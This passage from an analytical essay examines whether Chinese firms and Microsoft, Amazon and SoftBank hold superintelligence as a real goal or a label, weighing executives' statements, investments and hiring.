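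Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable but was only a beginning. In the translation published in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he describes superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can keep improving itself. He expects AI to reach superintelligence in three stages. Models first learn from humans by training on knowledge that people have written down. They then assist humans by using software and other tools to carry out tasks that people set, the stage Wu thought AI had reached. Finally, they surpass humans by improving themselves.

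Wu argued that AI needs two things to improve itself. The first is raw data from the physical world, because humans have already summarised most of what AI learns about that world today. A carmaker, for example, plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal meetings, but Wu argued that an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better one. The second is the ability to do its developers' work, such as building training systems, preparing data and redesigning the models. Each interaction with the world would then adjust the model slightly, and after countless rounds an early form of superintelligence would appear. Wu called this point a "singularity", after which technology would advance faster than anyone can imagine.

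This loop resembles the intelligence explosion that writers on AI risk warn about. Wu asked how humans would coexist with something more intelligent than themselves, but he said he was optimistic and turned to productivity. He predicted that every household, factory and company would have agents and robots working around the clock, and that each person might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them. He never mentioned losing control of AI, and he gave no date for superintelligence.

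*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) translates one passage from Wu more fully than Geopolitechs does. In that version, Wu says that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and he introduces ASI as the industry's name for what comes next. Almost by his own account, then, he picked up both the belief and the term second-hand from other companies. The idea of a singularity is harder to trace to the AI safety community, because futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had popularized it among people who welcomed the prospect.

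Wu was also speaking to software developers who rent computing power from Alibaba. He told them that AI would become the world's most important commodity and that perhaps only five or six cloud platforms would be big enough to supply it. As the head of a cloud business, he would want customers to believe this, though he may well believe it himself.

### Alibaba's money and its earlier statement

In early 2025, seven months before the keynote, Wu called AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal", according to a staged debate in ChinaTalk about whether China is racing to AGI. He reasoned that AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can do, and that wages make up half of global GDP, so whoever achieved it would create the world's largest industry. Wu's reasoning was entirely commercial, unlike the reasons Liang gave in 2023.

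Around the same time, Alibaba announced its plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which was more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (Zhang, 2025) reports that at the September conference Wu promised to exceed that sum. The original commitment came before Wu began promoting superintelligence, so it isn't evidence of how seriously he took the idea. Alibaba could also rent out the same data centres if AGI never arrived. ChinaTalk's skeptic adds that the plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent between $52 billion and $78 billion in 2024.

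The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to a Chinese rival, DeepSeek. Wu named AGI as the ultimate goal within weeks of DeepSeek's worldwide success in January 2025. DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the best American models. It also changed investors' minds. Allen Zhu, a well-known venture capitalist, had called people who believed in AGI "delusional" a year earlier, but in February 2025 he said DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

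But Alibaba may have wanted AGI before it was willing to say so. In 2020 its co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised China's regulators, who then stopped the record share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Afra Wang describes the years after that as a long silence, in which large companies stressed compliance and stability and their founders feared saying the wrong thing. DeepSeek's success, and the official approval it brought, made grand ambitions easier to announce. By then Alibaba had invested about $1 billion in Moonshot and, together with Tencent, $341 million in Zhipu, two start-ups that wanted to build AGI. Wu could have learned about the goal from their founders without reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

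### What Alibaba did in 2026

Alibaba had little computing power to spare for the last of Wu's three stages at the start of 2026. That January, Lin Junyang, technical lead for the company's Qwen models, spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates in part. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said that American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its own to meet delivery requirements. Alibaba may still want superintelligence, but it was not yet giving up much customer work to pursue it.

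By September Alibaba was experimenting with self-improvement. The company said in a press release, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent more than a month running its own training experiments, from designing the process to diagnosing errors. The model completed 33 cycles, and its score on the tests of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, rose from 40 to 45. Li (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that no human took part in the cycles, but that Alibaba combined them with other techniques for improving a trained model. So it's unclear how much of the gain came from the model's own work.

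According to Li, Wu now described the specific route to superintelligence as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly finds its own weaknesses and works out how to fix them. In 2025 he had made data from the physical world one of his two conditions. The experiments Alibaba reported a year later were in model training and chip design, which is closer to what American laboratories have in mind. Alibaba also said it was training Qwen 4 and that later versions would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

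Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports Wu's estimate that machines do less than 3% of the world's thinking. He expected them to end up doing 99.9% of cognitive work, just as they already did 99.9% of physical work. He also wanted Alibaba to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and called models, chips and cloud computing the company's long-term strategy. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, spoke at the same conference about raising productivity across thousands of industries, which is how Chinese technology executives usually talk about AI. The company evidently thought it could pursue superintelligence and ordinary business with the same investment.

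Alibaba announced these plans while American AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026). Wu closed his speech by saying that people would become more powerful as AI did. Rivalry and the prospect of a huge market explain Alibaba's behaviour well. Wu may also have a personal conviction about superintelligence, but everything he has said and done so far can be explained without it.

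### The founders of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, was working on large models well before Alibaba talked about AGI. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded it in 2019 to build on research there. He had created AMiner, a search system for academic work. He told the AGI-Next summit, which his company co-hosted, that he and his colleagues had begun to wonder whether machines could think even a little like humans. His laboratory was then well regarded internationally for its work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, but it put that work aside and moved everyone to large models.

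Few researchers abandon a field in which they are doing well for the sake of a slogan, so Tang's decision is good evidence of conviction, but weaker evidence that he wanted AGI in particular. Looking back after several years, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is, according to Chan. Tang, also looking back after several years, said more modestly that he had "happened to encounter AGI" and found that it suited his taste for long projects.

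Tang did not say what persuaded him to change direction. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and his laboratory, which studied language and knowledge, would have noticed it. He later adopted some of OpenAI's vocabulary. ChinaTalk quotes him describing Zhipu's research as concerned with "superintelligence and superalignment", and "superalignment" was OpenAI's name for its effort, begun in 2023, to keep superhuman AI under control. Tang probably developed the ambition through his own research, encouraged by OpenAI's results, and learned at least some of the language of AI risk secondhand.

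Yang Zhilin worked at two American laboratories, Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, before founding Moonshot in 2023. Chan reports that he chose the company's name because reaching AGI was his moonshot. He has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. His training abroad is the most likely source of this goal, although ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before he founded the company and presumably made investors more receptive. Neither of his former employers had founders worried about AI risk, and Meta didn't name AGI as its goal until 2024. While in America, Yang could have learned to build large models and met people who believed in AGI without working for DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

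He does seem to have heard the warnings. At the AGI-Next summit he quoted an answer from Kimi, Moonshot's own model, to the effect that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. The source of a chatbot's argument is hard to trace, but his choice to quote a reply to the fear suggests he had already encountered it.

MiniMax is the hardest of the three start-ups to explain. Yan Junjie came from SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, and founded MiniMax around the beginning of 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT. He has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Chinese Communists' retreat of the 1930s. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) reports that he also believes AGI must work with images and sound as well as text. That view would come naturally to someone who had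 worked at SenseTime, so it is slight evidence that Yan took up the goal out of conviction rather than imitation. But Qian also reports that MiniMax's Chinese peers widely regard it as a commercial company with no ambition to build AGI. Yan didn't need ChatGPT's example to start an AI company, but the founding date doesn't show that he started it to build AGI.

### Research heads from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

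Two larger companies have hired research leaders from American laboratories. CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are increasingly adopting the American vision of AI as they hire staff from American firms. The clearest example is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. He said at a Tencent event in 2026 that his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China.

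Yao brought this interest with him. He told the AGI-Next summit that when he was promoting his work in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, his first slide described autonomous learning as the most important aspect of ASI. He got the goal from his training abroad, or at least developed it there. But he called it a personal goal, and Tencent hasn't clearly adopted it. Yao said at the summit that Tencent was strongest in consumer products and would first think about how AI could serve its own business. He also said that Chinese researchers quickly master a method once somebody has proved it works, but prefer safe problems to ones that might have no solution.

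Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to lead research at Seed, the AI laboratory of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. He could have brought DeepMind's ambition with him, but ByteDance would have had reason to hire him even if it only wanted better chatbots and video tools. Qian notes that ByteDance, unlike Liang, sees world models as one pathway to AGI. The company seems more to be following rivals, with help from their former staff, than acting on a conviction it reached by itself.

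Yao and Wu Yonghui both came from laboratories whose founders worried about AI risk. If staff bring ideas about risk to Tencent and ByteDance, these two could easily be among those who do. Neither man seems to have been hired for that purpose, and both companies were building large models before they arrived.

### Do the companies mean it?

Afra Wang describes a "faith gap" in Chinese technology, where people constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. During a five-week visit in 2025, Wang saw an ordinary air conditioner sold as a "DeepSeek AI" product and a half-empty AI district in Shanghai that a professor dismissed as real estate. Wang found Eddie Wu's keynote full of ideas borrowed from Silicon Valley, but still took it as a sign that the mood was changing. That Wu borrowed the ideas is little evidence of whether he believes them.

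The label explanation fits hobbyists better than companies. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian studied Way to AGI, a collection of online guides that had attracted more than two million visitors since 2023. Among hundreds of documents, only two discussed AGI as a concept. Most of the others taught readers to use AI tools or make money from them. The wiki recommended 129 foreign sources, and Qian counted three that were explicitly about AGI, one of which was Yudkowsky. So Chinese readers could find the AI safety community's ideas, but few of these hobbyists were looking for them.

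Workers at Chinese and American companies may not differ much in how well they understand AGI. A reader of ChinaTalk argued that at many Chinese companies that talk about AGI, few employees have any idea what it means. Another reader replied that one could raise the same doubt about American companies outside the leading laboratories. That reply is fair, and a company can also pursue a goal that only its leaders and senior researchers care about.

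Much of the disagreement comes from treating China's government and its companies as one. The best-known case against a Chinese race is *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke published in The Wire China ten days before Wu's speech. They point out that the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, that Beijing has not made it a national priority, and that nobody has seen signs of a huge state project to build it. These are good reasons to doubt that the state is racing to AGI, but they are weak evidence of what Tang or Yang wants.

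Chan distinguishes between the views of China's leaders and those of the companies' founders. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, many foreigners translated it as AGI. A later article in the party's newspaper explained that the term meant general AI, as opposed to systems built for a single task. Xi Jinping didn't mention AGI at a special study session on AI in 2025. The founders talk about AGI often and openly, although they don't predict it as soon as their American counterparts do.

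Beijing's attitude makes the label explanation less convincing for statements up to the end of 2025. A company that wanted to please the national government would have talked about using AI in factories and hospitals. That changed somewhat in March 2026, when China's new five-year plan called for exploring ways to develop AGI and listed it separately from general-purpose models. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI rather than committed to it, and thinks scientists at universities and state-backed laboratories helped bring the idea into official plans. Companies that mention AGI now may be partly following the government's language, but Liang, Tang, Yang and Eddie Wu had all adopted the goal before the plan came out.

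Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes AGI as a less common subject in China, with Liang and Eddie Wu among the exceptions. It finds that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on how many people use their models and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. This differs from how American companies behave, but it doesn't show what the Chinese companies want, because the shortage of advanced chips would make them economise whether they were aiming at AGI or at better customer service. Qian thinks the shortage has also influenced their ideas about AGI. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, a belief that suits a country with many factories and too few chips.

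ChinaTalk staged a debate in early 2025 and found the skeptic more persuasive, mainly about the government but also about money. No major Chinese start-up apart from DeepSeek was then worth more than $3.3 billion, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. However, the small budgets at Zhipu and Moonshot mostly show what investors believed, since the founders were asking for more money.

The skeptics' position became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, one participant says the two models showed that American laboratories weren't pulling further ahead. A later article in The Wire China says analysts had wrongly inferred from Beijing's interest in using AI for economic growth that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

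The new models refute the claim that these companies had settled for building cheap applications. They're less useful for judging motives, because a company that only wanted to sell coding agents would also want the best model it could build. Qian makes a related point about MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. American laboratories would call that a step towards recursive self-improvement, but MiniMax didn't use the term. Whether a company announces AGI as its goal is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is working on the technology.

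Zhipu and Moonshot are probably serious about the goal. Their founders have stated it repeatedly and put most of their companies' effort into developing leading models. Alibaba is serious about it at least as a business plan. MiniMax may or may not be serious, and for Tencent and ByteDance there is better evidence about the people they hired than about the companies' own aims.

### What the other companies add to DeepSeek

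A professor at Zhipu, a researcher back from America at Moonshot and the chief executive of Alibaba, a large public company, all adopted the same goal as DeepSeek. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek was an isolated case, the project of one rich founder who answered to nobody. Few people in China were publicly warning about AI, and none of the three is known to have had direct contact with the AI safety community beforehand. Local AI safety advocates were evidently not necessary for the goal to spread.

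Most of these companies needed an example to follow. Moonshot and Alibaba stated their goal after ChatGPT, and Yao had worked at OpenAI. Only Zhipu seems to have committed to large models by the time High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, started buying AI chips in quantity, and Tang may already have been learning from OpenAI's published research. China therefore shows that the goal of AGI can spread through products, papers and job moves without the warnings that first accompanied it, but not that the goal would have arisen there if nobody elsewhere had taken it up first.

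Alibaba's history, unlike DeepSeek's, shows how the goal could spread from one Chinese company to another. Eddie Wu had Chinese examples in Liang and in start-ups in which Alibaba had already invested. By 2025 a Chinese company could take up the goal this way, one step further removed from the people who had feared AI.

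## Whether "superintelligence" at Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank is a goal or a label

By the time Eddie Wu introduced superintelligence to Alibaba's customers, much of the industry was using the word. Companies may have adopted it because they wanted to build superintelligence, or because they wanted to sound as if they did. Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank are good cases for testing the second explanation, since all three had large businesses before they mentioned AGI and could have kept running them under any slogan.

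### The case for a label

A company that announces superintelligence as its goal commits itself to very little. If a chief executive promises 20% growth in cloud revenue, shareholders can check a year later. It's much harder to show that a company has failed to build superintelligence, because the date is usually vague and there is no agreed test for it.

"Superintelligence" also has both a broad and a narrow meaning. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes it as AI that might be wiser than all of humanity combined, and calls it "better marketing than science" for now. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, similarly describes AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, but also promises a "medical superintelligence" that would diagnose illnesses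 and help plan treatment. In that narrower sense, Deep Blue was a chess superintelligence in 1997. A company can therefore use the broad meaning to attract attention and then deliver a system that fits the narrow one.

Suleyman's essay ends by inviting talented readers to apply for jobs, and he makes a similar appeal on the team's web page. The term "superintelligence" may also attract shareholders, who might accept heavy spending on data centres for longer if they expect it to produce superintelligence rather than a slightly better office assistant.

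In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, so the new name covers any software that meets it. The order can't have influenced companies that adopted the word "superintelligence" in 2024 or 2025, but it makes their later statements harder to interpret. An American company that mentions superintelligence in a bid for a federal contract may only be using the government's term for AI.

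Using the word "superintelligence" does have a drawback, though, because it frightens people. Suleyman evidently knew this, since he put "humanist" in front of it and assured readers that humanity would remain "at the top of the food chain".

### Costly choices

If superintelligence is a company's goal and not only a label, it should change what the company does, and the company should sometimes give something up for it. The company might pay for research that won't lead to a product soon, turn down revenue, or reorganise itself around the aim. DeepSeek passes this test fairly well, because Liang left products unimproved while his researchers worked on better models.

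Spending is evidence that superintelligence is a goal only if the company wouldn't have spent the money anyway. Data centres, which people often cite, are weak evidence because a cloud company can rent them out. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, according to *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026), but OpenAI alone had agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. As with Meta's spending, we have to ask what the company would have done if it had only wanted to sell the best AI products it could. We should be similarly cautious about reorganisations, because large companies reorganise all the time.

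A company can fail the test and still be sincere, because its managers may believe that selling useful products is the best way to fund superintelligence or to learn how to build it.

### Microsoft's first billion

On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella asked his team, "Did we get called to participate?" He had noticed that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was among the donors. GeekWire found the message among more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side selected the latest batch of exhibits to support its case, so they are a partial record, but the executives weren't writing for the public.

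Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon in 2016, and by early 2018 its executives were wondering whether to keep it. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI the year before and seen no sign of a coming breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that one was imminent, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable chips, but also worried that it might leave for Amazon and badmouth Microsoft.

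Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had suggested to OpenAI that the two companies work on extending human intellect instead of beating humans, but he sensed little interest. OpenAI was then training programs to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2, and Horvitz suspected this was partly because Musk wanted to show why people should worry about AI. At least one senior person at Microsoft therefore knew about the fears behind OpenAI and saw them as an obstacle to working together.

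Microsoft changed its mind because of Google. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange made public as a court exhibit, discusses how far Microsoft had fallen behind. Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed over game-playing stunts. But then they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, even with Google's design to work from. Google had the model at least six months before Microsoft started, and used the time to put it into products and move on to larger ones. Models like BERT had raised one measure of how well Google Search answered questions by ten percentage points. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale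 of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain "why I want us to do this". Five weeks later Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI, and Nadella and Altman spoke publicly about AGI. The public version of the email doesn't mention AGI, although the court redacted long passages. A confidential board memo that came out during the trial also shows that fear of falling behind Google drove the investment, according to GeekWire.

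Scott cared about OpenAI's ambition for engineering reasons. Laboratories that tried to do something enormous had to improve their data centres, chips, networks and software along the way, whereas Microsoft's own teams had smaller ambitions and had never needed to. On this view, a company can benefit from aiming at AGI even if it never gets there. The goal was therefore more than a label, although Scott valued it for the engineering improvements it led to.

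Other executives weren't thinking about AGI much either. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Hood pointed out that most of the money would come from OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because its work on large language models looked more promising than other approaches. So in 2019, AGI was mainly OpenAI's goal, and Microsoft was paying for a way to catch up with Google.

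### A contract about AGI

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave AGI something it rarely has, a legal consequence.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board alone | OpenAI, but an independent panel of experts must verify it | The announced changes don't mention AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Microsoft could lose access to later models once OpenAI declared AGI | Rights until 2032, including models built after AGI | Rights until 2032, no longer exclusive |
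| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, with limits on computing if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property before AGI | No announced change |

Accounts of the earlier restriction differ. Goldman and Kahn report that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban on using OpenAI's research to develop AGI. Suleyman called the cap on model size "a big limitation" for a company as large as Microsoft.

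Microsoft gave up something valuable by accepting these terms, but its choice suggests that AGI was not its goal. A company that badly wanted AGI and expected it soon would probably not have agreed to lose access to new models when it arrived. Microsoft's leaders may have thought the clause would never matter, which fits the doubts that Shum and Scott had expressed in 2018. Or they may have disliked the clause but had no better offer, because OpenAI insisted on withholding AGI from investors.

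Microsoft spent years trying to stop the arrival of AGI from disrupting its business. The clause mattered a great deal by 2025, when Microsoft was said to fear that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one impressive model (Fortune, 2025). The new terms, published on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), removed much of that risk, but OpenAI's revenue-share payments would still stop once the panel verified AGI. The following April the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as Microsoft put it.

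This helps explain Nadella's scepticism about AGI milestones. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies declaring they had reached such a milestone were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and proposed judging AI by whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. At the time, Microsoft could have lost a fortune if OpenAI had announced AGI, so he had a reason to belittle such announcements. But he probably meant what he said, since Microsoft's executives had doubted that AGI was near before they had any such contract to protect.

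### Suleyman's superintelligence team

Nine days after OpenAI published the new terms, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Its purpose was "humanist superintelligence", which he defined as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted systems that solve particular problems, with limits on how far they can act alone. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI, and wrote that Microsoft wouldn't pursue superintelligence as "a mountain for its own sake". Liang, by contrast, had been attracted to AGI partly because it was hard.

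Suleyman's best example was MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis system that correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against about 20% for human doctors. This was serious research that hadn't yet become a product. But a company could do it just to sell software to hospitals, and Microsoft later began building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic.

In March 2026 Microsoft combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, and put another executive in charge of the user experience so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. *Announcing Copilot leadership update* contains the messages Nadella and Suleyman sent to staff about the change. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was "doubling down on our superintelligence mission" and that its models should do well in evaluations, make AI cheaper to run, meet the needs of business customers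 and lead to research breakthroughs. Of these aims, only research breakthroughs clearly suggest superintelligence.

Fortune (2026) took the change as a sign that Microsoft was getting more serious about making its own models. The change was also a way to simplify a confusing range of products, since Microsoft had at one point offered more than a dozen Copilots. A company could have made the same change without any interest in superintelligence.

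In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models, including ones for reasoning, coding, transcription and images. Suleyman called them building blocks for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* emphasises that the team trained them from scratch, instead of copying the outputs of other laboratories' models, to achieve "long term self-sufficiency". This took more time and work than copying would have, but it makes sense for any company that had depended on OpenAI for years and wanted to stop. Nadella had worried about that dependence in internal emails that came out when he testified in 2026.

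The views of the team's own head are the hardest evidence to reconcile with superintelligence being a goal. By August 2026 the head was Ali Farhadi, who had joined Microsoft five months earlier from the Allen Institute for AI. Asked about AGI, Farhadi answered, "I don't understand what that means," according to GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). He expected AI companies to compete on cost, reliability and specialisation, and thought a narrow model often suited a business better than a bigger one. A researcher can dislike the term AGI and still be ambitious, as LeCun was at Meta, but Farhadi's priorities were those of a company that sells software to other companies.

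Microsoft's public plans in late 2026 also suggest that the word "superintelligence" was more useful for attracting researchers than for impressing shareholders. The company is reorganising its financial reports into two segments, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*, reports that Copilot leads its new strategy. If Microsoft had used "superintelligence" mainly to impress shareholders, it would probably have used the word more prominently in places like these.

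Suleyman is more likely to mean superintelligence as a goal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that in December 2026 he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. He wrote in March 2026 that he had come to Microsoft with "an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". But when Microsoft hired him two years earlier, Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, wrote about making AI products that people would love, and the company's contract with OpenAI then prevented much else. Either Suleyman arrived with an ambition that he had to set aside for a while, or he later remembered his reasons for joining in a way that suited his new job.

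Suleyman's past is one reason Microsoft is a poor test of whether the goal of AGI can spread without founders worried about AI risk. He had co-founded DeepMind more than a decade before Microsoft hired him, and his new team included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Suleyman's programme therefore both drew on laboratories with such founders.

For Microsoft as a company, superintelligence looks closer to a label than a goal. The company wants to build its own leading models and has spent heavily on them, but rivalry with Google and dependence on OpenAI explain nearly all of that. This holds even if Suleyman is entirely sincere about superintelligence, because Nadella decides what the models are for.

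### Amazon's AGI organisation

Amazon put AGI in the name of a team in 2023, but its leaders have rarely treated AGI as the company's mission. That summer Andy Jassy, the chief executive, asked Rohit Prasad, previously head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant, to lead a group building Amazon's most ambitious language models. Prasad became head scientist for artificial general intelligence and reported directly to Jassy. Alexa had been popular long before ChatGPT came out, but now looked old-fashioned beside it.

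Amazon had known about OpenAI's goal for much longer. AWS was one of OpenAI's original donors and supplied most of a $50 million computing deal, for which OpenAI committed only $10 million. In 2016 Altman complained to Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, especially about how OpenAI would help with its marketing. Amazon evidently saw OpenAI as a customer that could advertise its cloud. It did business with a laboratory founded partly out of fear of AI, but did not put AGI in a team's name until more than seven years later.

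Amazon later hired more ambitious people. In 2024 it recruited David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, along with much of his start-up, Adept, which had set out to build general intelligence. It also hired Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. That December it opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco, led by Luan, to develop agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds. These recruits may have brought the goal with them, but Amazon had chosen the name in 2023, so their arrival can't explain it.

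In March 2025 Amazon released the laboratory's Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms. Luan described AGI at the time as a system that could help people do anything they do on a computer. This target is demanding, but it leaves out much of what Legg means by full AGI, and it is very well suited to a company that sells computing services.

In December 2025 Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving and put the AGI organisation under Peter DeSantis, a long-serving AWS executive who would also run Amazon's work on custom chips and quantum computing. Abbeel took charge of research on the largest models, and Luan left early in 2026. Jassy had reorganised around AI, but he chose an infrastructure expert to lead the work. A company that wanted cheaper models running on its own chips would have made the same choice.

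Amazon hasn't given up any obvious revenue for AGI either. It has invested heavily in Anthropic, and it agreed in 2026 to put $50 billion into OpenAI. OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended that April, and AWS began offering OpenAI's models less than 24 hours later. Investing in two competitors and selling their models makes more sense if Amazon wants to make money from AI whoever wins than if it is determined to reach AGI first.

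Amazon's latest model shows similar priorities. In December 2026 the company released Ergo, which anyone can download, and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon was advertising a cheap model that was good enough for many customers. Some of its researchers probably do want to build AGI, but the company seems to use the term as little more than a label.

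### Masayoshi Son's mission

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2024 that he believed he was born to make superintelligence a reality, and that he was very serious about this. He expected AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years. In 2025 he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading provider of platforms for superintelligence.

Son traces his interest in superintelligence to the 1970s, when he was a student in California and saw a magazine photograph of a microprocessor. He says he wept because people had made something that might one day surpass the human brain. He has told this story many times since becoming famous and may have embellished it, but he was certainly interested in superintelligence before ChatGPT. SoftBank's 30-year vision, which he presented in 2010, forecast that computers would surpass the brain. At a conference in Barcelona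 in 2017, he predicted that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years and said this was why he was in a hurry to raise money. He often called the coming change the "singularity", as Kurzweil did.

Son's investments weaken this evidence of conviction. He had bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, which fitted his prediction. But his Vision Fund, which raised nearly $100 billion, put large sums into the ride-hailing company Uber and the office-rental company WeWork, and some into an app for finding dog walkers. It also bought a stake in Nvidia and sold all of it in early 2019, before the AI boom made those shares far more valuable. Someone investing mainly to bring about superintelligence would probably have kept Nvidia and not funded a dog-walking app. At that stage, superintelligence was at best a loose theme for a fund that invested in almost any fast-growing technology company.

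Son's investments came to match his words after ChatGPT was released. In 2023 he told shareholders that he talked to it almost every day, and that SoftBank would go on the offensive after a period of caution. SoftBank has since committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, joined its Stargate project to build data centres in the United States, and bought another chip designer, Ampere. In October 2025 it again sold all its Nvidia shares, this time for $5.8 billion, to help pay for these investments. Son later said he hadn't wanted to sell any of them.

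SoftBank does little AI research itself, so the costly-choice test can only be applied to how it invests. Selling shares that Son wanted to keep was a sacrifice, but an investor who simply expected OpenAI to become more valuable might have done the same. The size of the bet is more unusual, because most investors would have spread the risk, but Son has always liked huge bets. He became one of the world's richest investors largely through a $20 million investment in Alibaba in 2000, which had nothing to do with superintelligence.

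Son probably does want superintelligence, and has wanted some version of it for a long time. He is the clearest example outside China of a late adopter whose interest came before ChatGPT, and he has never mentioned the AI safety community when explaining its origin. But his interest had only a modest effect on SoftBank's investments until OpenAI showed him where to invest. Most of the money he now spends on superintelligence goes to OpenAI, which Altman and Musk started partly because they feared superintelligence.

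## Whether warnings about AI came along with the goal

OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI and were also afraid of it. Later companies should have picked up some of that fear if they adopted the goal by imitating OpenAI, but they had no need to share it if they adopted the goal out of rivalry.

Writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried mainly about loss of control, and many safety measures have little to do with that fear. Any company that sells a chatbot has a reason to stop it from explaining how to make a bomb, because customers and governments would blame the company. A late adopter that worries about loss of control is therefore more likely to have picked up the AI safety community's ideas than one that only guards against misuse.

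### What company leaders say

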